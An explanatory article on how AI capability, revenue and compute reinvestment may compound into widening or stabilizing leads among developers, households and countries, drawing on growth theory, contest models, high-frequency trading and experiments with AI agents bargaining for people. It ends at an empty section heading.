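# Compounding returns to AI capability and cumulative advantage

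## The loop from AI capability to wealth and back

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that does more useful work can earn its owner more money. The owner can spend that money on computing power to build a better system, and then earn more again, just as compound interest grows because past interest earns interest. If this pattern holds for AI, a company, household or country that starts slightly ahead may move further ahead each year without any new luck or skill. The pattern may fail if rivals copy the leader, customers refuse to pay more for a slightly better product, or each extra dollar of computing power adds less than the last.

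Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI systems. Training is the long calculation that sets a model's internal numbers before anyone uses it. Each request to the finished model then uses a small amount of compute. The frontier is the set of the most capable AI systems at a given time, so a frontier system can be ordinary a year later. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has many definitions. In economic models of the loop, it means AI able to do all the work that people can do, so its owner could add workers by adding machines.

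### The four links

AI capability brings in income. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) puts the third-quarter 2026 revenue of Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, at $16.95 billion, about twelve times the figure a year earlier. Most of it came from tokens, the small pieces of text or other data that a model processes and that customers pay for by volume, so income rises with the amount of work the models do. When a new model can finish a job that the old one could not, customers start paying for the tokens the job takes.

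Income then pays for compute, although investors often supply the money before the income arrives. Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) that the company also returned to an operating loss that quarter. It could carry the loss because investors had already supplied the cash. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentator's reading of the company's filing for its public share sale, Mowshowitz (2026) counts $141 billion raised, $131 billion on hand and roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy compute. Those commitments equal about twelve years of revenue at the third quarter's pace, so they depend on expected income. Outside money therefore lets a developer buy far more compute than its own earnings would allow, but investors can change their minds much faster than customers do.

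More compute lets developers build better systems, because they can train larger models on more data and run more of the experiments that lead to better training methods. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's finance chief writes that compute improves the models, better models bring more users, and revenue from those users pays for the next round of compute (Friar, 2026). OpenAI's compute grew from 0.2 gigawatts of electrical capacity in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025, while its annualized revenue grew from $2 billion to more than $20 billion. The two rose almost in step, but the figures don't measure capability, and a company that expects more customers will order more compute whether or not compute is what attracted them. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* describes the same cycle and adds that customers' use of the models gives the company feedback and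 a clearer view of future demand when it decides how much to build.

Finally, capable AI systems speed up AI research itself by writing code and running experiments, so the next system can arrive sooner or need less compute. This part of the loop can work even without paying customers. In Mowshowitz's reading, it is the core of Anthropic's business plan, under the name "closing the loop", and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. The plan is evidence of what the company believes, but it does not measure how much research has already sped up.

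### One turn of the loop

Harrow, an invented developer, rents 100,000 chips at $20,000 each per year, for a total of $2 billion. Staff and everything else cost another $2 billion. Customers pay Harrow $5 billion to use its model. Harrow spends the remaining $1 billion on renting 50,000 more chips for the following year.

Harrow's researchers use 150,000 chips to train a model that can carry out whole software projects, where the old one could only write short pieces of code. They also use the new model in their own experiments. With its help, they find a training method that gets the same result from fewer chips, some months sooner than they would have alone. The version Harrow sells is therefore better than 150,000 chips would have produced with the old method.

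Whether growth speeds up or slows down now depends on sales. Compute costs Harrow $3 billion this year. Suppose its other costs stay at $2 billion. If customers pay $8 billion, Harrow has $3 billion left and can double its chips to 300,000. If they pay $6 billion, it has $1 billion left, as it did the year before, and can add another 50,000. Its stock of chips then grows by a third, after growing by half the year before. Harrow completes the loop and gets bigger in both cases, but its growth accelerates only with the higher sales.

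Harrow also has a smaller rival, Pell, which started with 50,000 chips and added 40,000 while Harrow was adding its first 50,000. Pell had help from methods that Harrow's researchers had published. There are two ways to measure the distance between the firms:

| | Harrow's chips | Pell's chips | Relative gap (ratio) | Absolute gap (difference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100,000 | 50,000 | 2.0 | 50,000 |
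| One year later | 150,000 | 90,000 | 1.7 | 60,000 |

Pell is catching up in relative terms but falling further behind in absolute terms. Arguments about whether an AI leader is "pulling away" often go wrong by confusing the two. If Pell had added 25,000 chips, the ratio would have stayed at two. If it had added fewer, the ratio would have grown, because the relative gap widens when one percent more compute leads, after a full turn of the loop, to more than one percent more new investment.

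### Cumulative advantage

The idea that having more makes it easier to gain more is much older than AI. Sociologists call it cumulative advantage, or the Matthew effect, after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving to those who have and taking from those who have not. Robert Merton introduced the second name in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968) to describe how scientists receive credit. Nobel laureates interviewed by his colleague Harriet Zuckerman had said that famous scientists get too much credit, and unknown ones too little for work just as good. Merton saw the same process in the way universities gain resources. Six American universities produced 22 percent of the country's doctorates in the physical and biological sciences, but 69 percent of the doctorate holders who later became Nobel laureates. Their prestige drew research money and promising students, whose successes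 added to the prestige.

Students of unusual ability might have done well anywhere, so we can't tell from the universities' figures how much of the difference came from the resources. Two joint papers by the biologists Richard Lewontin and John Hubby come closer to a fair test. They appeared back to back in one issue of a journal, with Hubby's name first on one and Lewontin's first on the other. Merton, in *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988), reports that other scientists cited Hubby's paper about 310 times and Lewontin's about 525 times. Both men attributed the difference to Lewontin being better known among the papers' readers. The comparison is still imperfect, because one paper described a method and the other gave the results of using it.

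Chance alone can produce very large differences under such a rule. In *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* (1976), the historian of science Derek de Solla Price used urns to model why a few papers collect so many of the citations. A player starts with 1,000 urns, each holding one red ball and one black, and draws a ball from the first. If it is red, the player puts it back with an extra red ball and draws again; if it is black, the player moves on to the next urn. The chance of drawing red from an urn is one half at first, then two thirds, then three quarters. About 500 of the urns will give black on the first draw, and about ten will give at least 99 reds in a row, although all the urns started the same.

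Price's rule rewards success but doesn't punish failure, whereas in the verse in Matthew the poor lose even the little they have. The same distinction between falling behind and losing what one has applies to AI. A country whose economy grows by two percent a year while the leader's grows by ten becomes relatively poorer, but its people may still live better than before. A worker whose wage falls because a machine does the job more cheaply, however, is worse off in absolute terms.

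Cumulative advantage can also level off. In his second paper, Merton asked why Harvard, Columbia and Rockefeller, despite their advantages, had only about a third of the American laureates rather than nearly all. He offered some answers, which he called speculation. Talented young researchers may not want to stay in the shadow of eminent elders. A rich university has to divide its money among many departments, so a poorer one can compete by concentrating its money on a few. Governments may spread research funds more widely because voters dislike seeing them go to the same places.

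A scientist's early lead in grants from one funder can disappear. *Early-career setback and future career impact* compared scientists who narrowly won funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with others who narrowly missed it. Those who missed received on average $0.29 million less from the NIH over the next five years, but the difference was gone in the five years after that. The narrow winners did get significantly more from the National Science Foundation, so the result shows the gap closing at the NIH, not in research funding as a whole.

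A lead in AI could compound or stabilize. In a divergent regime, the relative gap keeps growing after the original cause of the lead has gone. Harrow might have started ahead only because it ordered its chips before a shortage, and still be pulling away years after the shortage ended. In a stabilizing regime, the relative gap shrinks or settles at a finite level. Harrow might then remain twice the size of Pell indefinitely, without its advantage compounding. Diffusion, the spread of a leader's technology to others by copying, trade, publication or leaks, favours the stabilizing regime because followers get the technology for much less than the leader paid to develop it.

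### Developers, households and countries

AI developers run the whole loop themselves. Households mostly take part through what they own. A family with shares in AI companies or data centers receives some of the income and can buy more shares with it. If a family lives only on wages, AI may raise or lower them. Countries take part through the developers, chip factories, power stations and data centers on their territory, and through the taxes these pay. A country with none of these can still become more productive by using AI services bought from abroad.

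The answer could differ across the three. Strong competition could keep developers close together and prevent any of them from holding a lead for long, while the wealth gap widens between capital owners as a group and people who own no capital. Or one country could stay far ahead in building AI while cheap access to it lets poorer countries grow faster than before.

### When every system does what its owner wants

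Much AI safety research concerns alignment, the problem of making an AI system do what its designers or users intend. Solving that problem would not settle how the gains from AI are divided. An aligned system would still be used for its owner's benefit. People who own neither the system nor shares in the company that owns it would get no direct income from it, and could lose wages because of it.

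Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and states serve people reasonably well today in large part because they need people's work. Consumers have money to spend because they earn it, and a government that depends on taxes from labour has reason to give its citizens a say. If AI takes over the work, people could lose income and political influence together, even if each AI system follows its designers' intentions. The companies that gain could use their wealth to shape the rules in their own favour. In the milder outcome, people stay prosperous but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the worse one, AI systems outcompete people for land and energy, leaving them struggling to meet basic needs.

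This argument is about incentives, and it holds only if the process runs for a long time without interruption. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as a shared assumption. That assumption may not hold, because people losing their wages would still have votes for some time and could use them to tax AI companies, slow them down or claim a share of their profits. Kulveit and colleagues expect such resistance to weaken as the companies' economic power grows. If so, much would depend on how early people acted and how many already owned some of the capital.

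## When a lead grows, holds or shrinks

A short equation shows when Harrow, the larger of the two invented developers, pulls further ahead of Pell in relative terms.

Let K be a developer's stock of compute. Suppose capability rises in proportion to K^a (K to the power a), and income in proportion to capability to the power b. With a = 0.5, four times the compute gives twice the capability. With b = 2, twice the capability gives four times the income. Income is then proportional to K^(ab), and if the developer spends a fixed share of it on new compute, the stock grows as

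dK/dt = sK^φ, where φ = ab.

The left side is the compute added per year. The constant s combines the reinvestment rate with the price of compute. The exponent φ is the loop elasticity, which means that a one percent larger stock leads to about φ percent more new investment.

Capability has no natural unit, so a and b mean little on their own. Squaring every capability score doubles a and halves b but leaves φ unchanged. Researchers can therefore estimate φ from compute and income without agreeing on how to measure intelligence. φ can exceed 1 even when compute has diminishing returns, for example when a = 0.5 and b is above 2.

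An estimate of φ can be too low when the trailing side uses the leader's published methods. Harrow had twice Pell's chips and added 1.25 times as many as Pell did (50,000 against 40,000), which suggests a φ of about 0.32. But if Pell would have added only 25,000 without Harrow's methods, φ would be 1, and the estimate of 0.32 mixes the effect of the loop with that of diffusion.

### Three paths for two actors

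Dividing the equation by K gives the percentage growth rate, sK^(φ−1). When φ is below 1, this rate falls as the stock grows, so the smaller actor grows faster. When φ is exactly 1, all actors grow at the same rate, s. When φ is above 1, the larger actor grows faster.

The full solution shows where the ratio ends up. If K₀ is the starting stock and φ is not 1, then

K^(1−φ) = K₀^(1−φ) + (1−φ)st.

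For φ below 1, the last term is the same for both actors and keeps growing. It eventually far outweighs the difference in their starting stocks, so the ratio tends to 1. For φ = 1, the solution is K₀e^(st), so the ratio stays constant. For φ above 1, the last term is negative and brings the right side to zero sooner for the actor that started with more. The leader's stock then becomes infinite while the follower's is still finite, so the ratio grows without bound.

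Take starting stocks of 2 and 1, s = 0.1, and ten years:

| φ | Leader | Follower | Relative gap (ratio) | Absolute gap (difference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.66 | 2.25 | 1.63 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 5.44 | 2.72 | 2.00 | 2.72 |
| 1.5 | 23.31 | 4.00 | 5.83 | 19.31 |

Even with φ = 0.5, the absolute gap grows from 1 to 1.41. After a hundred years the ratio would have fallen to 1.14, but the gap would exceed 5. A leader that adds more compute than its rival every year for a century may therefore still be in a stabilizing regime.

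With φ = 1.5, the leader's stock becomes infinite after about 14 years and the follower's after 20. No real stock can become infinite, so φ has to fall before then, perhaps because the leader runs short of customers or electricity. Divergence can still create a very large lead before it stops.

The same three cases appear when growth is partly random, although luck can then affect who wins. *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback* (Gottfried and Grosskinsky, 2023) models a market in which customers arrive one at a time and tend to choose firms that already have many customers. Unlike Price's urns, which each ran alone, these firms compete for the same customers. A firm with k customers attracts the next one with probability proportional to k^β, so β has the same role as φ. With β below 1, otherwise identical firms end up with equal shares, whatever shares they started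 with. At 1, the shares settle at values that depend on early luck. Above 1, a single firm wins every customer from some point on. Luck can decide which firm wins if the market is still small, but if it is already large, the starting shares predict the winner almost perfectly.

### When the stock wears out

Chips fail and go out of date, so a developer has to spend part of its income just to keep the stock it has. If the stock loses a fraction δ each year, the equation becomes dK/dt = sK^φ − δK. The stock holds steady where investment equals the loss. Setting sK^φ = δK and solving for K gives

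K∗ = (δ/s)^(1/(φ−1)).

For φ below 1, K∗ is stable. An actor below K∗ invests more than it loses and grows towards it, while an actor above K∗ shrinks towards it. With φ = 0.5, s = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, both actors in the example approach a stock of 4, so the absolute and relative gaps between them both close. At φ = 1 there is no such level, and every actor grows or shrinks at the rate s − δ.

For φ above 1, K∗ is an unstable threshold. An actor above it grows faster and faster, while one below it shrinks because it cannot replace what it loses to depreciation. With φ = 1.5, s = 0.1 and δ = 0.12, the threshold is 1.44, between the two starting stocks. After ten years the leader has grown from 2 to about 2.75 and the follower has shrunk from 1 to about 0.77. The ratio between them is 3.6, less than the 5.8 without depreciation, but the follower's stock is now shrinking as well as falling further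 behind the leader's.

The threshold depends on the reinvestment rate, s. If the follower raised s from 0.1 to 0.13, its threshold would drop to 0.85 and it would start to grow. Early investment in a smaller developer can therefore start it growing, as well as make it larger. Households can face a similar threshold, which economists call a poverty trap.

### The same cases in growth theory

Economists have long used equations of this form for whole economies. In the Solow model, the standard account of growth through investment, output rises with capital to a power below 1. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) gives the example of a country that keeps adding machines but has the same workers and the same technology. Eventually the workers have as many machines as they can handle, and another adds very little. Reinvestment alone therefore cannot sustain growth,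 and in the long run output per person rises only as fast as technology improves. Under competition, the exponent in this model equals the share of income that goes to capital. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) puts that share at 42 percent for American private business in 2023, which would make φ about 0.42.

Automation can raise the exponent. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones describe a model in which the exponent, α, is the share of tasks that machines do. If technology improves by g percent a year, output per person grows by g/(1−α) percent. With g at 1, growth is 1.5 percent when machines do a third of the tasks, 3 percent at two thirds, and 10 percent at nine tenths. The model fits the past poorly, because automation continued through most of the twentieth century while American growth and the capital share stayed fairly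 stable.

When machines do every task, the exponent on capital reaches 1 and output equals technology (A) times capital (K), which gives the AK model its name. Growth no longer fades, because each new machine adds as much as the last. If A also keeps improving, the growth rate rises without limit but stays finite at every date. Aghion and colleagues call this a Type I explosion.

Ideas produce increasing returns because any number of factories can use the same design, while only one workforce at a time can use a factory. Doubling the workers and machines should therefore double output even without new designs, and any new designs add to that. This is the basis of the growth models that followed the economist Paul Romer's work. But growth accelerates only if people can increase all the important inputs by reinvesting output. Davidson argues that until about 1880 they could, because more output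 fed more people, who had more ideas. Then richer families began to have fewer children, and growth in the leading economies settled at about 2 percent per person a year.

AI workers would restore the missing link, since output can buy more of them. Aghion and colleagues show that if AI takes over all research, output can become infinite in finite time, a Type II explosion. This is the φ = 1.5 row of the table applied to an economy. An explosion may not require complete automation. When the elasticity of substitution between tasks is exactly 1, so that plenty of one can make up for a shortage of another, an explosion is possible if machines do half of the tasks in production and half in research.

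Two feedback loops can produce explosive growth together even if each would slow down alone. In the model of *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), accumulating data lets firms automate more tasks, and accumulating capital provides the machines to do it. Together they make output unbounded in finite time, while growth stays finite with only one.

### Would AI make growth explode?

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, define explosive growth as world output rising more than 30 percent above its previous peak in a year. In their increasing-returns argument, growth accelerates if r + d is above 1. Here d is the percentage rise in output from one percent more of every physical input, including AI workers, and r is the percentage by which technology grows when research effort grows by one percent. They take an estimate of about 0.32 for r from earlier work on the American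 economy. At that value, ideas are getting much harder to find, but d only needs to exceed 0.68. If copying a factory and its workforce doubles output, d is 1 and the condition holds easily.

Growth could also be very fast with φ at 1. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the compute for one AI worker would cost about $15,000 at 2023 hardware prices, assuming a common guess of how much computation a human brain does. An economy that reinvested a fifth of its output in such workers and other capital would grow by about 30 percent a year, with no new technology. If the brain actually does ten times as much computation, the economy would have to reinvest everything it produced to grow that fast.

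The main objection is that some tasks may resist automation. When tasks complement each other, output depends most on the scarcest one. Jones and Tonetti calculate what would happen if AI became infinitely productive at all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of the economy. Output would rise by only 18 percent if the elasticity of substitution between tasks were 0.3, but would more than triple if it were 0.75.

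Erdil and Besiroglu get much larger numbers from similar assumptions. If machines take over 90 percent of tasks and the elasticity is one third, output rises 32-fold. Part of the difference is that they automate far more of the economy and let the people and machines freed by automation move to the remaining tasks. Without that move, output rises only about threefold. The dispute is therefore partly about how fast displaced workers can switch occupations, for example from programming to nursing or electrical work.

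Jones and Tonetti also simulate the whole loop, automating both production and research. They calculate an elasticity for the entire economy that works like φ. If AI continues the historical pattern of private business, this elasticity is 0.95. Growth then speeds up so slowly that incomes in 2060 are only 13 percent above the old trend, although growth approaches 19 percent a year in the very long run. If every machine improves as fast as those in the computer industry have, the elasticity is 2.06. Growth then passes 6 percent by 2030, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. If 5 percent of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve at those tasks.

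These elasticities rest on a weak measurement. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated in each period, a step they call heroic. Their shorthand formula implies that halving the automation rate for private business would lower the elasticity from about 1 to about 0.6. The calculation shows that the result depends heavily on a few parameters, but it does not yet establish whether the economy's elasticity is above or below 1.

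Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the gap between the two groups' forecasts largely to weak links. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that the large gains will come late, because growth accelerates only once machines have taken over the vast majority of these links. In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor disputes how much weak links will constrain growth, and expects growth to reach at least 30 percent by 2040 because automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti assume.

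Other limits might hold even if machines did every task. Aghion and colleagues point out that AI could get better at finding good ideas without increasing the number left to find, so they might still run out. Physical processes can also lag behind computation. Computers have become about a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War, while power plants have improved modestly and face a thermodynamic limit. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that such ceilings are far away. They estimate that the world could use about a hundred times as much built-up land and a thousand times as much energy. A hundredfold rise in output would allow almost 18 years of growth at 30 percent a year.

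They give most of the nine objections they consider, including regulation and slow automation, less than a one-in-three chance of preventing explosive growth. Overall, they judge explosive growth about as likely as not this century if AGI arrives in that time. These are personal probabilities, and the models behind them describe growth far faster than any economists have observed.

### Private and aggregate returns

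Explosive growth in total output would not by itself make owners' shares diverge. Aggregate returns describe how the whole economy's growth depends on the total stock, while private returns describe how one actor's growth depends on its own stock.

Suppose two people hold 2 and 1 units of the same fund, which owns all the AI capital in an economy with φ = 1.5. The percentage return depends on the fund's total, so both earn the same rate. After ten years, with s = 0.1 as before, the fund has grown from 3 to about 167, of which the larger holder has 111 and the smaller 56. With separate loops, as in the table above, they ended with 23 and 4. Sharing the fund makes both much richer and keeps the ratio between them at two to one, although the absolute gap grows from 1 to about 56.

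A lead can also grow while total growth slows. In Gottfried and Grosskinsky's model, exactly one customer arrives at each step, so the market's percentage growth rate falls over time. Yet when β is above 1, one firm still ends up with nearly the whole market. Economic growth figures therefore cannot show whether a leading developer is pulling away, and a growing lead is not evidence that explosive economic growth is about to begin.

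Actors' shares of the total diverge when an actor's own rate of return rises with how much it already has. A developer might earn more per chip because it has more chips, for example if customers pay a large premium for the best model. A rich family might get into investments that are closed to small savers. If everyone can buy the same stocks at the same price, this source of divergence disappears, however fast stock prices rise.

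Lasting differences in saving or returns can also make shares diverge. At φ = 1, an actor with s = 0.11 gains on one with s = 0.10 by about one percent a year. A ratio of 2 becomes 2.2 after a decade and 4 after seventy years, and it keeps growing. At φ = 0.5, the same difference in s makes the ratio settle at 1.21. Gottfried and Grosskinsky find the same pattern when some firms are more attractive than others. At β = 1 the most attractive firm's share tends to 100 percent, while for typical feedback rules with β below 1 each firm keeps a stable share. Random gains and losses can make wealth diverge even among people who save at the same rate. Links between two economies can help or hinder the one that is behind.

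At φ = 1, the ratio between the two actors' stocks stops growing once they save and earn at the same rates. At φ above 1, equal saving rates are not enough to stop the divergence, because the larger stock still earns more per unit.

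## How a capability lead turns into income

In the loop, income rises with capability to the power b, and b depends on what people use the AI for. Halving the errors in a translated manual makes it worth more to its readers, whatever other translations exist, but a legal brief helps a client only if it beats the other side's. Trading, bargaining, bidding for contracts and racing for patents are also contests. An inventor who finishes a week after a rival may be unable to sell an equally good invention.

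Competition between sellers can make income depend on relative quality, even when the work is valuable in itself. Suppose a job is worth $100 to a customer if Harrow's model does it and $90 if Pell's does. If Pell charges $20, the customer gains $70 by choosing Pell, so Harrow can charge at most $30, which is $10 more than Pell. If Pell's model could not do the job at all, Harrow could charge up to $100. A lead therefore earns the most on jobs that only the leader's system can do, and much less once a rival's system can do them too.

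### Superstars

A small lead can bring in a lot of money when the best seller can serve many customers. The economist Sherwin Rosen modelled this in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981). The Minneapolis Fed's *Perfectly competitive superstars* recounts that Rosen had noticed that top performers earn far more than those in the second rank, although most customers would struggle to tell them apart.

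The most capable sellers earn more partly because customers will pay extra for quality. Living Economics, an economics website, gives the example of a surgeon who saves 10 percent more lives than other surgeons and can charge more than 10 percent extra. Higher prices don't explain why these sellers also have so many of the customers. Rosen looked at the cost of serving one more customer to explain that. A singer can sell the same recording to millions of people, whereas a surgeon has to operate on patients one at a time.

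In Rosen's model, a customer who buys a service of quality q pays a price p and also gives up some time and trouble, s. With AI, s could be the time spent explaining a task and checking the result. Customers compare sellers by the total cost per unit of quality, (p + s)/q. Competition drives this to the same value, v, for every seller, so

p = vq − s.

With v = 1 and s = 0.5, a seller of quality 1 charges 0.5 and a seller of quality 1.1 charges 0.6, so 10 percent higher quality brings a 20 percent higher price. Suppose the cost of serving one more customer rises in proportion to the number of customers. Each seller then adds customers until that cost equals the price, so the better seller serves 20 percent more customers and has 44 percent more revenue. Over this range, b is about 3.8.

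An AI model falls somewhere between the surgeon and the recording. Its developer can copy it freely, but running each copy takes compute. If the leader runs short of chips, some customers will have to use the second-best model.

### How decisive is a lead?

A formula that the economist Gordon Tullock introduced in 1980 describes contests in general. Tullock was studying how people spend money to win favours from governments, but the formula works equally well for capability. If two contestants have capabilities c₁ and c₂, the first wins

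c₁^m / (c₁^m + c₂^m)

of the prize. When the contest has a single winner, the same expression gives the first contestant's chance of winning. The exponent m measures how decisive a lead is. At m = 0 the contest is a coin toss, and at very high m the better contestant almost always wins. A contestant who is 10 percent more capable does this well:

| m | Leader's share | Leader's winnings per $1 won by the rival |
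|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | $1.10 |
| 10 | 72% | $2.59 |
| 50 | 99% | $117 |

A contestant who becomes one percent more capable wins about m(1 − p) percent more, where p now stands for its current share of the prize. For two equal contestants at m = 10, this gives b = 5. For the leader in the last row of the table, b is only about 0.4, because it already wins nearly all of the prize.

Few firms earn all their income from contests. A firm's overall b is the average across its sources of income, weighted by how much each brings in. If nine tenths of its income comes from ordinary work with b = 1, and one tenth from evenly matched contests with m = 10, its overall b is 1.4. With a = 0.8, this raises the loop elasticity from 0.8 to 1.12. A fairly small amount of contest work could therefore turn a shrinking lead into a growing one.

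The leader's relative lead can keep growing even after its winnings have reached their ceiling, because the ratio of the two firms' winnings is (c₁/c₂)^m. Suppose Harrow has twice Pell's chips and a is 0.5, so Harrow is 1.41 times as capable. Suppose also that both firms get all their income from a single contest and reinvest the same share of it. At m = 1, Harrow wins 1.41 times as much as Pell, which is too little to maintain a two-to-one lead in chips. At m = 2, it wins exactly twice as much and the ratio holds. At m = 10, it wins 32 times as much. In general, the relative gap grows when the product am is above 1, even if the prize stays the same size. As with b, the value of m depends on the scale used to measure capability, but am does not.

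### The race for speed in stock markets

High-frequency trading firms, which use computers to buy and sell within tiny fractions of a second, compete in contests with a very high m. When the price of a stock-index future changes in Chicago, the prices of related assets elsewhere are briefly out of date. The first firm to trade those assets at the old price can make an almost certain profit.

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) traces these races to the design of exchanges. An exchange handles orders one at a time as they arrive. Even if every firm sees the news at the same moment, one order has to come first, and its sender takes the profit. In the paper's data, competition raised the speed a firm needed to profit this way but did not make the opportunities smaller or rarer.

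Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, used nine weeks of messages from the London Stock Exchange in 2015. These included failed messages from firms that lost a race, which ordinary market data omit because an order that arrives too late changes nothing on the exchange. A typical stock among the hundred largest had 537 races a day, and the winner most often beat the next firm by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. An average race was worth only about £2, but races made up about 22 percent of trading in these stocks. Extrapolating to stock markets worldwide, Aquilina and colleagues estimated the total value of races at around $5 billion a year.

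Six firms won 82 percent of the races but also accounted for 87 percent of the losses, so even the best firms lost often. In about 4 percent of races, random delays inside the exchange's computers let the later message go first. If several firms are nearly equal and compete thousands of times a day, a tiny lead can therefore decide almost every contest without giving any one firm the whole market.

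A leading group can keep its advantage. *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* (Baron, Brogaard and colleagues, 2017) covers 16 high-frequency trading firms in 25 large Swedish stocks from 2010 to 2014. A firm's speed rank explained its revenue better than its absolute speed did. The fastest firms caught more trading opportunities but did not earn more per krona traded. To test whether speed was the cause, Baron and colleagues used two upgrades that let firms place faster equipment at the Stockholm exchange. Firms that moved up the speed ranking did better afterwards. The industry became much faster over the five years and new firms entered, but revenue stayed just as concentrated. Entrants were typically slower, earned less and were more likely to leave.

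### Spending the prize on the race

Competing for the prize may leave little profit, because contestants spend money trying to win it. Let r be the exponent on spending in Tullock's formula. If contestants compete by buying compute, r equals am. Two equal contestants who each try to maximize their own profit will each spend r/4 of the prize. For a prize of $100 and r = 1, each spends $25 and wins $50 on average, for an average profit of $25. At r = 2, each spends $50 and makes no profit on average. More rivals also reduce profit. With r = 1, ten equal contestants spend a total of $90 competing for the same $100 prize.

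A high am makes a lead grow, but it can also make the lead expensive to get. Spending may fall once one contestant is far ahead, since a rival with little hope of winning has less reason to try.

Trading firms have spent money on microwave links, undersea cables and sites next to exchanges. Cramton and colleagues call this race for speed socially wasteful, because everyone could already see the information the firms were racing to use. Other investors pay for it through worse prices, and Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would cut investors' trading costs by 17 percent. But the winners do not seem to have spent all their gains. In the public filings of five trading firms, Baron and colleagues found no sign that higher revenue came with higher costs. Five firms are a small sample, and firms that fail early are unlikely to publish accounts.

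Unlike a microwave link, compute has many other uses. A developer that overbuys chips to win one kind of contest can use them for ordinary work until they wear out. Its shareholders may lose money on the race even as its capability grows.

Rules can also reduce how much a small lead is worth. Cramton and colleagues propose that financial exchanges collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and fill them together at a single price. Being a few millionths of a second faster would then rarely matter, and firms would have to compete on price. Courts, patent offices and governments buying from contractors can also change the value of a small lead.

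### AI agents that bargain for people

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested whether people get better deals when a more capable AI agent negotiates on their behalf. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees, each with $100 to spend, about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agents to behave. The agents then advertised goods, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system without consulting the employees.

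Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Participants learned of the difference only after answering a survey. In the real market, which was one of the all-Opus copies, agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the owners then met to exchange the goods.

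In the mixed markets, people completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku. Anthropic also compared the prices of 161 items that sold at least twice across the four markets. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12 and the mean about $20, so each effect was roughly an eighth of the mean. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. Items offered by Opus were also about seven percentage points more likely to sell, but that difference could be due to chance.

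People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice their disadvantage. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku averaged 4.06. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what they got with Opus and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily arise by chance. Someone who can't see the loss has little reason to pay for a better agent. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no detectable difference to prices once Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices of people who gave that instruction.

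The participants were volunteers from the company that made both models, and they were trading small things with colleagues. Companies with more money at stake might try to manipulate each other's agents. The price estimates could also be too high, because Opus may have been better at finding good opportunities as well as at haggling. The raw averages are even harder to interpret because the goods were not all the same. Opus agents sold goods to Haiku agents for an average of $24.18 and to other Opus agents for $18.63, but the difference for the same item was less than half as large.

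*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) simulated AI agents bargaining over electronics, vehicles and real estate, and found that sellers lost more than buyers by using a weak agent. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The baseline was a deal between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest negotiators in the study. Buyers who used weaker models against it paid about 2 percent more. Sellers who used weaker models took in 9.5 percent less on average, and 14 percent less with GPT-3.5, the weakest. The average deal was worth about $1.4 million, so real estate dominates these figures. The models were also old, and some failed to follow basic instructions. One of the smallest agreed to pay more than its owner's budget in almost 12 percent of cases.

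Newer models make fewer mistakes when they negotiate. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A seller and a buyer had to agree on a quantity and a payment, and only the buyer knew how much demand to expect. The weakest group of models achieved 91.0 percent of the possible joint gain and the strongest group 98.9 percent. The weakest group also accepted loss-making contracts in 19.2 percent of its deals, while the strongest never did. Better agents can therefore make both sides richer, which an analysis based on a contest over a fixed prize leaves out.

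The division of that gain depended on more than capability. Among OpenAI's models, the stronger one did better as both buyer and seller. GPT-5.2 earned $931 on average when selling to the smaller GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini earned $680 when selling to GPT-5.2. Between companies, a model's general capability did not reliably predict its share. Alibaba's best model, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27 percent of the gain when it sold to the best models of the other two companies. Greater capability did not lead to more even splits either. When the three companies' best models bargained against copies of themselves, the buyer's share ranged from 38 to 91 percent.

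The two agents' patience had the largest effect on how they split the gain. Liang and Xu told both agents how much each side would lose from delay, and these numbers accounted for 90 percent of the variation in shares that their design could explain. An owner can tell an agent to act more patiently than the owner is, at no cost. Rivals can do the same, so this advantage should be easy to copy, although the best level of patience differed between models and roles. All nine models also split the gain more evenly than theory predicts. In one setting, the predicted share for an impatient buyer was about 13 percent, but the buyers got 40 percent.

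### Good agents on both sides

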